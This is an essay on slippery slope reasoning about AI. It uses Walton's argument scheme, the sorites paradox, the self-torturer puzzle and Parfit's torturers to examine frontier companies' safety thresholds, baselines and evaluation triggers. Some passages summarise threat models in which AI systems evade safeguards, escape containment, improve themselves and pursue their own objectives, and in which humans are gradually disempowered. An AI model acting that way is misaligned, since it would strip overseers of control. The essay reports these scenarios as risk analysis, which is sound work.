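# Slippery slope arguments about AI: when small gains in capability add up to danger

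## What a slippery slope argument is, and the forms it takes about AI

Suppose an AI company lets a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, improve the pipeline that trains the company's models. The gain is modest and nobody minds. Some months later the agent also runs experiments, and after that it picks which results to build on. Eventually AI systems are designing their own successors, and no person can follow the work or stop it. Someone who opposes the first permission because it leads, through the later ones, to that outcome is making a slippery slope argument.

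More generally, a slippery slope argument opposes a first step, harmless or even attractive in itself, on the ground that it leads through further small steps to an outcome that people should avoid. Such arguments are common in disputes about abortion, euthanasia, gun control, genetic engineering and free speech, and now AI. The early steps of the example come from *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026). Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces further improvements. Lorica, a commentator wary of new regulation, used the steps to question whether such a rule would have a clear meaning. It is unclear, for example, whether the rule would cover a coding agent's work on a training pipeline, or whether it would matter if the agent ran the experiments and selected the best results. These cases lie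 on a continuum with no agreed line, but a slippery slope also requires something that moves people from one step to the next.

### Walton's scheme

Philosophers and lawyers have defined the slippery slope argument in ways that do not agree with one another. The most detailed attempt at a common form is that of the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*. Walton imagined a deliberation between an agent, who is thinking of doing something, and a critic, who advises against it. Write A0 for the action that the agent has in mind, and A1, A2 and so on up to An for the actions that would follow. The critic's argument has six premises:

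1. Initial premise: the agent is considering A0.
2. Sequential premise: A0 would lead to A1, A1 to A2, and so on to An.
3. Indeterminacy premise: the sequence contains a stretch, from Ax to Ay, whose beginning and end nobody can fix. Walton calls this stretch the gray zone.
4. Control premise: the agent can still stop until some point in the gray zone, and nobody can specify that point in advance.
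5. Loss of control premise: past that point the agent cannot stop and goes on to An.
6. Catastrophic outcome premise: An is a catastrophe, which the agent should avoid if possible.

The conclusion is that the agent should not do A0. Walton calls whatever pushes the agent from one step to the next a "driver". Precedent, public acceptance, vagueness and habit can all be drivers, and different ones can operate on different parts of the slope. In the scheme, drivers are extra premises that support either the claim that one step leads to another or the claim that the agent loses control.

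Walton complained that the literature offered no clear example of a reasonable slippery slope argument, so he made one up. Someone at a party offers Alice, a student, a free sample of heroin. She puts off the decision and tells her father Bob, who reads about addiction and comes back with an argument. The initial premise is that Alice is considering taking the drug. If she takes it once, she will very likely take it again, and she may see no harm for a while. The first driver is the immediate pleasure. People differ in how easily they become addicted, so nobody can tell her which dose will make her an addict. She can stop whenever she likes until she is addicted, but then she loses that control. The second driver is that her body has adjusted to the drug, so stopping brings cravings, nausea and tremors. She ends up losing her family, career, health or life. Bob concludes that she should not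 take heroin even once.

The cause of Alice's slide changes partway down the slope, which is easy to overlook. Pleasure brings her into the gray zone and withdrawal keeps her there, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The coding agent fits the scheme less well. The company is considering a first permission, and the final outcome is bad enough. A critic could plausibly say that saved time drives the early steps, since every permission spares researchers some work, and that lost understanding drives the later ones, since staff who no longer read the code cannot judge when to stop. But the critic would have to show that saved time and lost understanding have these effects inside an AI company, whereas Bob could look up how tolerance and withdrawal work.

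The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the standard definitions for deductive arguments. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Few slippery slope arguments are meant to meet this standard. Bob does not claim that every person who tries heroin dies of it, and Walton treats the argument as defeasible, meaning that it holds only until somebody raises a good enough objection. We can call such an argument sound only in a looser sense, if its premises are true or well supported and together give good enough reason to refuse the first step.

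How much reason is enough also depends on what one would lose by refusing, which Walton's premises do not include. Alice loses little by declining. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, raised the harder case in which taking the step and refusing it could each lead to something bad later.

### Arguments that resemble it

Walton noticed that students who have just learned the term "slippery slope" apply it to every warning about consequences. A plain argument from negative consequences has a single premise, that doing A will plausibly lead to bad consequences. Slippery slope arguments are a minority of arguments from negative consequences. Walton illustrated the difference with two examples from the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford. One person might oppose legalizing cannabis because more people would get lung disease. Another might oppose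 it because attitudes to harder drugs would soften and legislators would in time legalize heroin too. Only the second argument is a slippery slope, because it relies on intermediate steps. Likewise, someone who opposes releasing an AI model because criminals could immediately use it to write malware is making a plain argument from consequences. Someone who objects that this release will make the next, more dangerous one harder to refuse is making a slippery slope argument.

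A different kind of warning concerns a single event that causes the whole catastrophe at once. In much of the older writing about AI catastrophe, AI systems seize control rapidly, without a long middle stretch in which people could still have stopped. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts these "decisive" accounts with a newer class of gradual ones. Someone who warns of a single event has to show that it is possible and would be enough to cause the catastrophe, while someone who warns of a slippery slope has to show that each step makes the next more likely, which takes longer.

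An appeal to consistency needs no prediction. A company that insists on safety tests for one model and waives them for an equally capable one is already inconsistent, whatever happens later. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, separates slopes from both consistency and precedent, since a precedent binds people only to treat similar cases alike, while a slope leads them to outcomes they did not foresee. Walton, however, counts precedent as one of the drivers of a slope, because a court's ruling in one case becomes a ground for its ruling in the next. The sorites paradox, in which removing single grains never seems to turn a heap into something else, has the same gray zone as a slippery slope, but it is not an argument about what to do.

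### Why textbooks call it a fallacy

Logic textbooks have listed the slippery slope among the informal fallacies at least since Monroe Beardsley's in 1966, although Beardsley added in a later edition that some slippery slope arguments are good. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a chapter in an open textbook from the University of Arizona, teaches students what textbooks usually teach, which is to ask whether each link in the chain is both possible and probable. More car accidents will probably raise insurance rates, for example, but are unlikely to make the authorities outlaw driving altogether. By this test, an argument fails because it has a bad link, not because of its form. Stancu (2024), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, reports a similar view from pragma-dialectics, a theory that judges arguments by the rules of a fair discussion. Under this theory, a speaker commits the fallacy by predicting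 a bad outcome without giving any reason for the prediction.

People rarely give the reason. Walton observed that, in practice, speakers state the first step and the disaster and leave the listener to fill in the steps between. In February 2015, Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, and opponents called it the first step on the road to designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton thought this reply basically correct as things stood, since nobody had described how the first step would lead to designer babies, though it might have done so.

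Arguments about AI often spell out more of the intermediate steps but leave out the decision that people are supposed to refuse. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, reconstructs speakers' reasoning as chains of steps. In one chain, which it attributes to ten speakers, AI systems become more capable, more agentic and able to improve or copy themselves; they evade safeguards or escape containment; humans cannot keep pace; and the systems pursue their own objectives, with catastrophic results. None of these four steps is a human decision that a critic could advise against, so in this summary form the chain is a forecast, perhaps a correct one. It becomes a slippery slope argument when somebody adds which step people should refuse and why refusing it would change what comes after.

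Some objections to slippery slope arguments go deeper than missing steps. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), collected objections from rational choice theory. The automaton objection is that people can make the good decision now and refuse the bad one later, so the argument seems to treat them as machines that cannot help doing wrong. The imputation objection is that a foreseeable disaster should already count against the first step, which then would not look attractive. The presentism objection is that the argument privileges today's values, although the people who take the final step may have come to want its outcome. Rizzo and Whitman hold that slippery slope arguments can survive all of these objections.

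Volokh's reply to the automaton objection is that the people who take the first step are often not the people who take the last. A voter may be sure of rejecting a later law and still have reason to fear that other voters, or judges, will accept it. Similarly, an AI company can trust its own future judgment but not that of its competitors, its future managers or a government.

### Logical slopes and causal slopes

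Hinton uses the term "slippery slope argument" only for cases where the first step logically commits people to the later ones, or at least takes away their grounds for refusing. Hinton's scheme is therefore shorter than Walton's. Accepting proposal (a) would break a principle that people have accepted until now. They need that principle to argue against proposals (b), (c) and so on to (z). Since (z) is clearly undesirable, they should reject (a). Bob's warning to Alice would not qualify, because she breaks no such principle as she slides into dependence. She knows that she should stop, and never commits herself to the view that another dose is reasonable. Hinton compares her to a polluted river, in which first the wildlife dies and then people are in danger. In both cases one thing causes another, so Hinton classes an argument about either as an ordinary argument from material consequences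 "with greater story-telling".

Hinton also objects to the gray zone. If Alice is still in control after the first dose, that dose is not slippery, and it is hard to see why Bob should warn her against it in particular. On a logical slope, a person loses control immediately, at the same time as they give up the principle.

This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a warning can be worth heeding even when the outcome is uncertain. No one can tell Alice where her gray zone begins, so she can't rely on a plan to stop before she reaches it. That gives her a reason to be careful with the first dose, even if most people could stop after it. Hinton is right, though, about the kind of support Bob needs. Alice can learn how big the danger is only from facts about how often people who try heroin become addicted, not from reasoning about principles.

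Rizzo and Whitman's view is closer to Hinton's, though not identical. They describe slippery slopes as "slopes of arguments" and leave purely causal chains aside. But they deny that one argument strictly entails the next; accepting one only makes people more likely to accept the next. Causes may also contribute, provided they act through people's reasons. Controls on retail prices, for example, lead suppliers to produce less, and consumers facing the shortage then vote for controls on the suppliers' costs.

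Volokh drops the restriction and uses the broadest definition in the literature. He counts as a slippery slope any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. For example, gun registration might lead to confiscation by changing what the public thinks of gun ownership, or merely by telling the police which houses to search. Someone who fears confiscation has the same reason to worry in either case.

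The broad definition works better for AI. Many of the links that people fear, such as a development process that speeds itself up or a workforce that forgets how to work without its software, don't involve anyone abandoning a principle, and a definition that excluded them would leave out most of the dispute. Hinton's distinction is still useful for choosing the test. We can test a logical link by asking whether the first step really breaks the principle, but we need empirical evidence to test a causal one.

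### The forms it takes about AI

In slippery slope arguments about AI, the steps may be gains in capability. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to a book on why building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, argues from the history of the human brain. In gross anatomy, a human brain differs from a chimpanzee's mainly in being three or four times larger. Brains in the human lineage kept getting slightly bigger and better, with no sudden change, and that was enough to open a huge gap in what the two species can do. The text concludes that the same can probably happen with AI, so people should respond before the gap is visible. This is only one case, and an imperfect match for AI. The text grants that language or science need not act as a threshold for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. But the example does show that a series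 of small improvements can end in a large difference in kind.

In another form of the argument, parts that do little damage alone become dangerous together. Jedlička describes such a scenario, which Kasirzadeh published in 2025. It begins with manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Each of these is harmful, but none is a catastrophe. They slowly converge, weaken the institutions that would have absorbed a shock, and end in an irreversible collapse of society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in nearly the same terms, as an accumulation of less severe disruptions until some critical event sets off the catastrophe, and stresses that no single agent or defining event is responsible.

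That last feature makes Walton's scheme hard to apply, because the scheme has one agent facing a first step, A0, and a critic advising that agent. Here nobody faces A0. An argument of this form can guide action only if it identifies a part that somebody could withhold. This is easier when the parts belong to one system. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* mentions long-term memory as an ability in which AI systems may lag, and suggests that their practical ability could jump once the last missing piece is in place. A developer who knew which piece that was could decide not to add it, but the text's point is that nobody knows.

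The steps can also be decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how companies might hand their affairs over to AI without meaning to. Each gain in efficiency deepens their dependence, and people who try to oversee the work find that business now moves faster than they can follow. Replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable, because a firm that held back would lose money at once. Companies give up control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Of the examples here, this one comes closest to Walton's full scheme, because it has agents, choices, competition that drives them, and a point of no return that no one notices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the idea from the economy to society at large.

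Opponents of regulation use the decision form too. According to Fortune (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in June 2023 that even attempts to moderate "egregiously terrible" AI output would inevitably lead to a slippery slope, with outside groups demanding ever more censorship. As a logical slope, this argument fails Hinton's test, which requires a principle that people currently uphold. Andreessen admitted that any platform has to restrict some speech, such as incitement to violence, so a principle of no restrictions was not in force. The argument could still describe a causal slope, since each concession might encourage the next demand. But that claim needs supporting cases, and Andreessen cited no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far, so his argument does not show that the slide is inevitable.

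### The reassurance argument

The reassurance argument is the reverse of all these forms. If the last model was safe and the new one is only slightly more capable, the reasoning goes, then the new one is safe too. People can reason the same way about a new permission or a relaxed rule. Both kinds of argument start from the fact that each step is small, but people who fear the slope conclude that there will be no obvious place to stop, while those who feel reassured conclude that they don't need one.

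*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* uses nuclear fission to show how smooth growth can still lead to a runaway process. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has found roughly exponential growth over several years, a smooth curve that one could call "comfortingly incremental". But in a mass of uranium, each neutron produces some average number of further neutrons, and the reaction peters out if that average is just below one and runs away if it is just above. Adding a little uranium can move the average smoothly past one without changing the physics of each collision.

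This refutation succeeds, within limits, because it shows that a small step can have a large effect, so the safety of the last model does not by itself establish the safety of the next. It does not establish that AI development has anything like the neutron number, and *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* concedes that no one knows where the thresholds lie. Reassurance about a new model can still be reasonable if it is based on more than the model's resemblance to the last one, such as tests of the new model itself or knowledge that the harm in question grows only in proportion to capability.

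The alarming arguments need just as much support. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of *Gradual Disempowerment* include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in history people have organized, fought over new technologies and changed their minds. Jedlička's evidence is mostly historical analogy, which cannot settle how strong the resistance to AI will be, but it is fair to demand that anyone who describes a slope say both what pushes people down it and what might hold them back. The next question is which mechanism links one step to the next, and what evidence there is that it operates in AI.

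## Vagueness and the repeated small step

Perhaps nothing carries people from one step to the next except that "safe" is a vague word, and nobody can say which step would go too far. Applied to a long series of models, the reassurance argument then looks like this:

1. Model 0 is safe.
2. If model 0 is safe, so is model 1.
3. If model 1 is safe, so is model 2.
4. The same holds for every later pair, up to model N.
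5. Therefore model N is safe.

The argument uses only modus ponens, the rule that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P, then Q". Applying a valid rule N times keeps the argument valid, so if model N is dangerous, a premise must be false. Nobody disputes that model 0 is safe, so one of the conditionals must be false. Yet each one looks true, because it is hard to believe that so small a change could make a safe model dangerous.

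This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, applied to AI models instead of grains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the paradox needs an ordered series in which a word applies to the first member but not the last, and neighbors differ only slightly in whatever decides whether the word applies.

If we order AI models by general capability, a small overall gain can hide a large gain in the ability to write malware. The conditional for that pair of models is then simply false, and there is no paradox. So suppose instead that we order the models by risk, and that every step is small.

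### Where the argument goes wrong

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If the boundary of "safe" falls between models 57 and 58, for example, then the claim "if model 57 is safe, so is model 58" is false. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that speakers' use of a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody could survey all of that use or work out how it does so. This theory leaves ordinary logic unchanged. But even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe, and it is odd to suppose that the way people talk has already drawn a line between models 57 and 58.

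Supervaluationists think instead that people have never settled exactly what "safe" means, and that it could be sharpened in many acceptable ways. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers one sharpening in its sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. Someone else might choose one in a million. Each definition gives a last safe model, but the two models differ. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true under every acceptable sharpening, so it is true that some conditional fails, even though no particular conditional fails under all of them. Critics find it strange that there can be a last safe model when no particular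 model is the last safe one. They add that "acceptable sharpening" is itself vague.

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). As risk grows, "this model is safe" gradually becomes less true. In the system that goes back to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional whose "then" part is less true than its "if" part falls short of 1 by the difference. If "model 0 is safe" is true to degree 1 and "model 1 is safe" to degree 0.99, the conditional between them is true to degree 0.99. If the degree drops by 0.01 at every step, "safe" is true to degree 0.9 for model 10, 0.5 for model 50 and 0 for model 100. If we know only that each of the hundred conditional premises is true to degree 0.99 *or more*, the conclusion that model 100 is safe could have any degree of truth from 0 to 1.

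A degree of 0.5 means that model 50 is a borderline case, not that it has a 50% probability of being safe. Degree theorists disagree about whether the argument is valid. If validity only requires that fully true premises guarantee a fully true conclusion, the argument is valid, but it has premises that are not fully true. Kenton Machina proposed that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise, which would make this argument invalid. The main objection to all such theories is that nobody has explained what it means for a claim to be 0.99 true, or why the number should not be 0.98.

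Philosophers have not agreed on which of the three theories is correct, but someone deciding about AI doesn't need to know, because the long chain of reasoning from model 0 to model N fails under all three.

### Neither "never start" nor "never stop"

The paradox also runs backward. Model N is unsafe, and if any model is unsafe, so is the one just before it. Therefore model 0 is unsafe. Whether people conclude from the lack of a line that the first step is already too much or that we can always go on, they rely on the claim that neighboring models are either both safe or both unsafe. That claim leads to contradictory conclusions, so it cannot be right, and vagueness by itself supports neither position. Vagueness also does not show that people lose control anywhere in Walton's gray zone.

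Safe and dangerous levels of capability can be clearly different even if no sharp line separates them. People can tell blue from green, although no shade is the last blue one before green. A company can reasonably set a capability threshold somewhere in the borderline region, even though its exact position will be a little arbitrary.

Even people who reject the rest of Williamson's theory can use his idea that our knowledge of where vague words apply is inexact. This means we can know that something is blue only if things very slightly different in color are blue too. In the same way, a company can know that model n is safe only if model n+1 is also safe. This justifies the reassurance argument for only one step, from model n to model n+1. It does not follow that the company *knows* model n+1 is safe, and it needs new evidence of that before it can extend the argument to model n+2.

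The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some extra training. Once these gains use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. How wide a buffer should be is a hard empirical question. The AI company Anthropic once had a policy that called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in one area its tests had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

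### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, posed a puzzle about what to choose that is related to the sorites, which is a puzzle about what to call things. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it in detail in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. A woman wears a device on her wrist that passes an electric current through her. The device is off at setting 0. Each time she turns it up by one setting, she receives $100,000, but she can never turn it down again, and she will wear it for a very long time, perhaps forever. She cannot feel any difference between neighboring settings, but at some high setting the pain is unbearable, and she would return all the money and pay extra to be back at zero.

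At every setting it seems reasonable to take the money, since the next setting feels the same. But if she always takes it, she ends up at a setting she desperately wants to leave. Her preferences are circular, because she prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1 and so on, yet prefers setting 0 to the high ones. Under standard theories of rational choice, this makes her irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman find that verdict unhelpful on its own, because her preferences look so ordinary and the theory does not explain what is wrong with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses such puzzles alongside addiction and environmental destruction, where a series of choices can harm people even though each one seems to benefit them.

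Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy reply that neighboring settings are not really the same to her. Suppose she first tries all the settings many times, in different orders, and describes the pain each time. At one setting she might call the pain moderate in 3.7% of the trials and slight in all the others, while at the next setting she calls it moderate in 4%. She should then expect a little more pain at the higher setting, and at some point another $100,000 will not make up for the added pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe the setting at other times. This objection seems weak, since she will have to live through those other times.

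Their second objection is better, and uses smoking as its example. If every cigarette does a little lasting damage, a smoker can look for the point where the next one does more harm than it is worth. But suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Then if one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the ten-thousandth, and a smoker who finds the whole habit unacceptable can't identify a particular cigarette at which to stop. AI releases could follow either pattern. If each release adds to what attackers can do, a company can look for the one that adds too much. But if each carries the same small chance of disaster, no release will look worse than the last, and the company must decide in advance how many it is willing to risk.

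White (2017) describes the most common reply: the self-torturer should make a reasonable plan at the start about when to stop, and then keep to it. Supporters of this reply have to explain why she should not revise the plan when she reaches the chosen setting and sees that one more step would feel no different. One explanation is that she has learned nothing new, because she foresaw this situation when she made the plan. White thinks the reply leaves out something important. It has an additional weakness when applied to AI, because a company learns new things between releases. Some of them will be good reasons to change the plan, and outsiders can find it hard to tell those reasons from the mere thought that one more step would make no difference.

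Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution is that some of our aims are vague projects, which no single moment completes or ruins. The self-torturer's aim of a life without serious pain is one of these. No particular turn of the dial defeats it, but she has to stop somewhere to achieve it, and she can work that out by ordinary means-end reasoning. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that vague projects give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice if they merely produce instances of the paradox of the heap, and that the argument fails even for the self-torturer. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each further step is always the best way to satisfy her preferences, but denies that she always ought to take it. Whoever is right, the self-torturer does better if she stops early with some of the money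 than if she refuses the first turn, and much better than if she keeps turning the dial indefinitely.

The self-torturer makes all the decisions and bears all the pain herself. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in which many people share the decisions and the pain. A thousand torturers each press a button once. Each press increases the current through a thousand victims, too slightly for any victim to notice, and after the last press all of them are in agony. Every torturer can truthfully say that nobody would have felt the difference if he had stayed at home. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because of effects too small to perceive, and also because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. A personal plan to stop early would not help, because each torturer presses only once. The torturers would need an agreement with one another, as would companies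 that each add a little to the same danger.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Whether safety testers notice small increases in risk adding up depends largely on what they compare each new system with. Suppose a company makes 24 releases, each 3% riskier than the one before. The last is about twice as risky as the original system (1.03^24 ≈ 2.03). A rule against any release more than 5% riskier than its predecessor uses a moving baseline and allows all 24. A rule against any release more than 25% riskier than the original uses a fixed baseline and blocks the eighth release, which is the first to exceed the limit, at 27%.

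Measurement error makes the contrast worse. If the tests cannot detect differences below 5%, the company will honestly report no change 24 times in a row. If it compared each release with the original, the same tests would detect a difference by the second release. Similarly, the self-torturer cannot feel one turn of the dial but can easily feel fifty.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use fixed baselines to define their main capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. For AI self-improvement, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can replace a world-leading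 specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, for example if the team had only the best AI models of 2023. If each model were instead compared with the previous one, a series of models could go from useless to indispensable without any of them crossing such a threshold, because each would add only a little help.

Fixed baselines have drawbacks. Someone has to keep the old system or its test results usable. A model that would have been dangerous in 2021 may also be less so once defenders have better tools, and a comparison with 2021 will not show this. A company therefore has some reason to compare each new model with both the previous model and a fixed baseline, but only the comparison with the fixed baseline can reveal accumulated drift.

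### Models that add little, or resemble a tested one

Developers sometimes defend a release by pointing out that dangerous people could get nearly the same help elsewhere. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and defines it as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This can be correct for a single release. If four competitors already offer the same help with cyberattacks, a fifth model makes little difference.

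But five such claims can mislead when taken together. Once all five models are available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, although withdrawing all five would change a great deal. Parfit's torturers are in the same position. The baseline has also moved, because each company treats the others' models as already part of the world. The first company to offer the dangerous help could not have used this argument, because no other model offered that help yet.

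OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards. The condition about overall risk is a better protection if OpenAI adds up successive adjustments. If it judged each one separately, it could approve a long series of them because no single adjustment "meaningfully" increased risk.

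Anthropic deals with the problem mainly through disclosure and approval. It commits to saying when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk others have already created. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company can therefore signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed. The public would learn about the absolute risk as well as the smaller marginal risk, but the reporting would not itself stop anyone from proceeding.

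Another common defense is that the new model resembles one that has already passed its tests. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of reasoning as substitution, in which a claim about one thing stands in for a claim about a similar thing. Substitution is legitimate if the developer separately supports the assumption that the two are alike in the relevant way. Overall resemblance is poor support, because a model may share its predecessor's architecture and most of its training but have newly learned to find software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues also require developers to show that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable together. Developers tend to assume this when they assess each area of risk separately.

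The older system may never have been safe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often compare an AI system with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. "No worse than before" is then a conclusion about relative risk, and a reader who takes it to mean "safe" is assuming that the older system was safe.

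### When a new model needs fresh evaluation

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. If it determines that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

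The trigger's baseline moves only when Anthropic publishes an analysis, so small gains add up in the meantime, which makes it a better baseline than the previous release. If "significantly" meant 10%, a series of 3% steps would trigger an analysis at the fourth release, whereas comparing each model with its predecessor would never trigger one. But "significantly" has no number attached, and Anthropic decides when a model qualifies. The timetable does not depend on that judgment, because the date arrives however small each step has looked. In February 2026 Anthropic was also applying a trigger with a fixed baseline. It had promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly exceeding Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6.

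OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and AI agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, even if only its own staff use them. It also includes major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Incremental updates are covered only if they increase capabilities by an unexpectedly large amount. When OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

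The exemption avoids a lot of unnecessary testing, since most compressed models are weaker than the originals. But it also turns the reassurance argument into a rule, and its reasoning is partly circular, because testing is the main way to discover an unexpected gain, and an unexpected gain is what makes testing necessary. Occasionally running a full test of a minor update, and comparing it with the last model that OpenAI fully evaluated, would fix this with modest extra effort.

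OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, partly fills this gap. It requires OpenAI to record why it accepts a model's remaining risk and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must also consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training or new integrations raise the risk.

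*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way. OpenAI was still using the existing one on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before public release. Each review happens because the model is about to reach more people, even if it has not become more capable.

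## The probability that the first step leads to the last

Vagueness can make it hard to say where to stop, but it doesn't push anyone onward. A critic who advises against a first step also has to show how likely the later ones are. In Walton's notation, A0 is the step under discussion and An is the catastrophe. The probability of the whole slide is then a product:

P(A1, A2, …, An | A0) = P(A1 | A0) × P(A2 | A0, A1) × … × P(An | A0, A1, …, An−1)

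The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of A2 once people have taken steps A0 and A1, in a world that may differ a lot from today's. The formula holds for any sequence of events, as long as each factor is conditional on all the earlier steps.

Such products shrink quickly. If each of five steps has a probability of 0.9, the whole slide has a probability of 0.59. If each has a probability of 0.6, every single step is more likely than not, yet the slide has a probability of only 0.08. Five equally probable steps need about 0.87 each to make the slide as likely as not. (The same arithmetic governs how often an AI system gets through a long task without a mistake.)

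### The difference made

The catastrophe might happen even if people refuse the first step, so a slide with a probability of 0.59 is not by itself a good reason to refuse. The case for refusing depends on the probability of the catastrophe if people take the step minus its probability if they refuse. Both probabilities cover every route to the catastrophe, including routes that the critic never described. Volokh's broad definition, on which a first decision materially raises the probability of a worse one, already refers to this difference.

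The decision rule is to refuse the step when

difference made × loss > benefit of the step,

with the loss and the benefit in the same units. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $100 like a certain loss of $1. Someone who especially dreads catastrophes can count the loss as larger.

The company with the coding agent is now deciding whether to let the agent run experiments without a researcher approving each one. The numbers here are invented. If the company agrees, there is an 80% chance that the agent will later choose which results to build on. If it does, there is a 60% chance that it will go on to design the next model's training, and if that happens, a 50% chance that the staff will no longer be able to check its work. If all of these things happen, there is a 10% chance that a faulty model will cause an accident costing $20 billion. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 2.4%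 chance of an accident by this route. Accidents that happen in other ways add 0.6%, for a total of 3%.

If the company refuses, the accident is still possible, because managers may grant the same permission next year under pressure from competitors. Suppose refusing lowers the probability of the accident from 3% to 2%. That reduction is worth $200 million (0.01 × $20 billion), so if the permission would save $50 million, the company should refuse it. But if refusing only delays the permission by a few months and lowers the probability to 2.9%, the reduction is worth $20 million, which is less than the saving, and the company should grant the permission. A critic who multiplied the whole 3% by the loss would get $600 million in both cases, and would wrongly advise refusing in the second.

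Refusing the permission can also increase the risk. If it drives customers to a competitor with weaker checks, the probability of an accident might rise to 3.5%, and granting the permission would be safer. The decision also depends on whose losses are counted. If only $2 billion of the $20 billion loss would fall on the company, and it counted only its own losses, it would value the one-percentage-point difference at $20 million. It would then take a step that does more harm than good overall.

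### Two opposite errors

People often overlook how quickly probabilities shrink when multiplied, because a story with plausible steps feels likely. In *"And the Next Thing You Know . . ."*, Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025) asked 500 people to rate how logical short arguments were. Some participants read that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke. Others read the same argument without the $20. On average, participants found the arguments more logical with the middle step, yet Dan cannot be more likely to go broke by way of the $20 than to go broke at all. The participants were rating logic, not probability, and a middle step may suggest a mechanism they had not considered. Even so, the result suggests that a critic can make a slope more convincing by adding a step, even though each added step might not happen.

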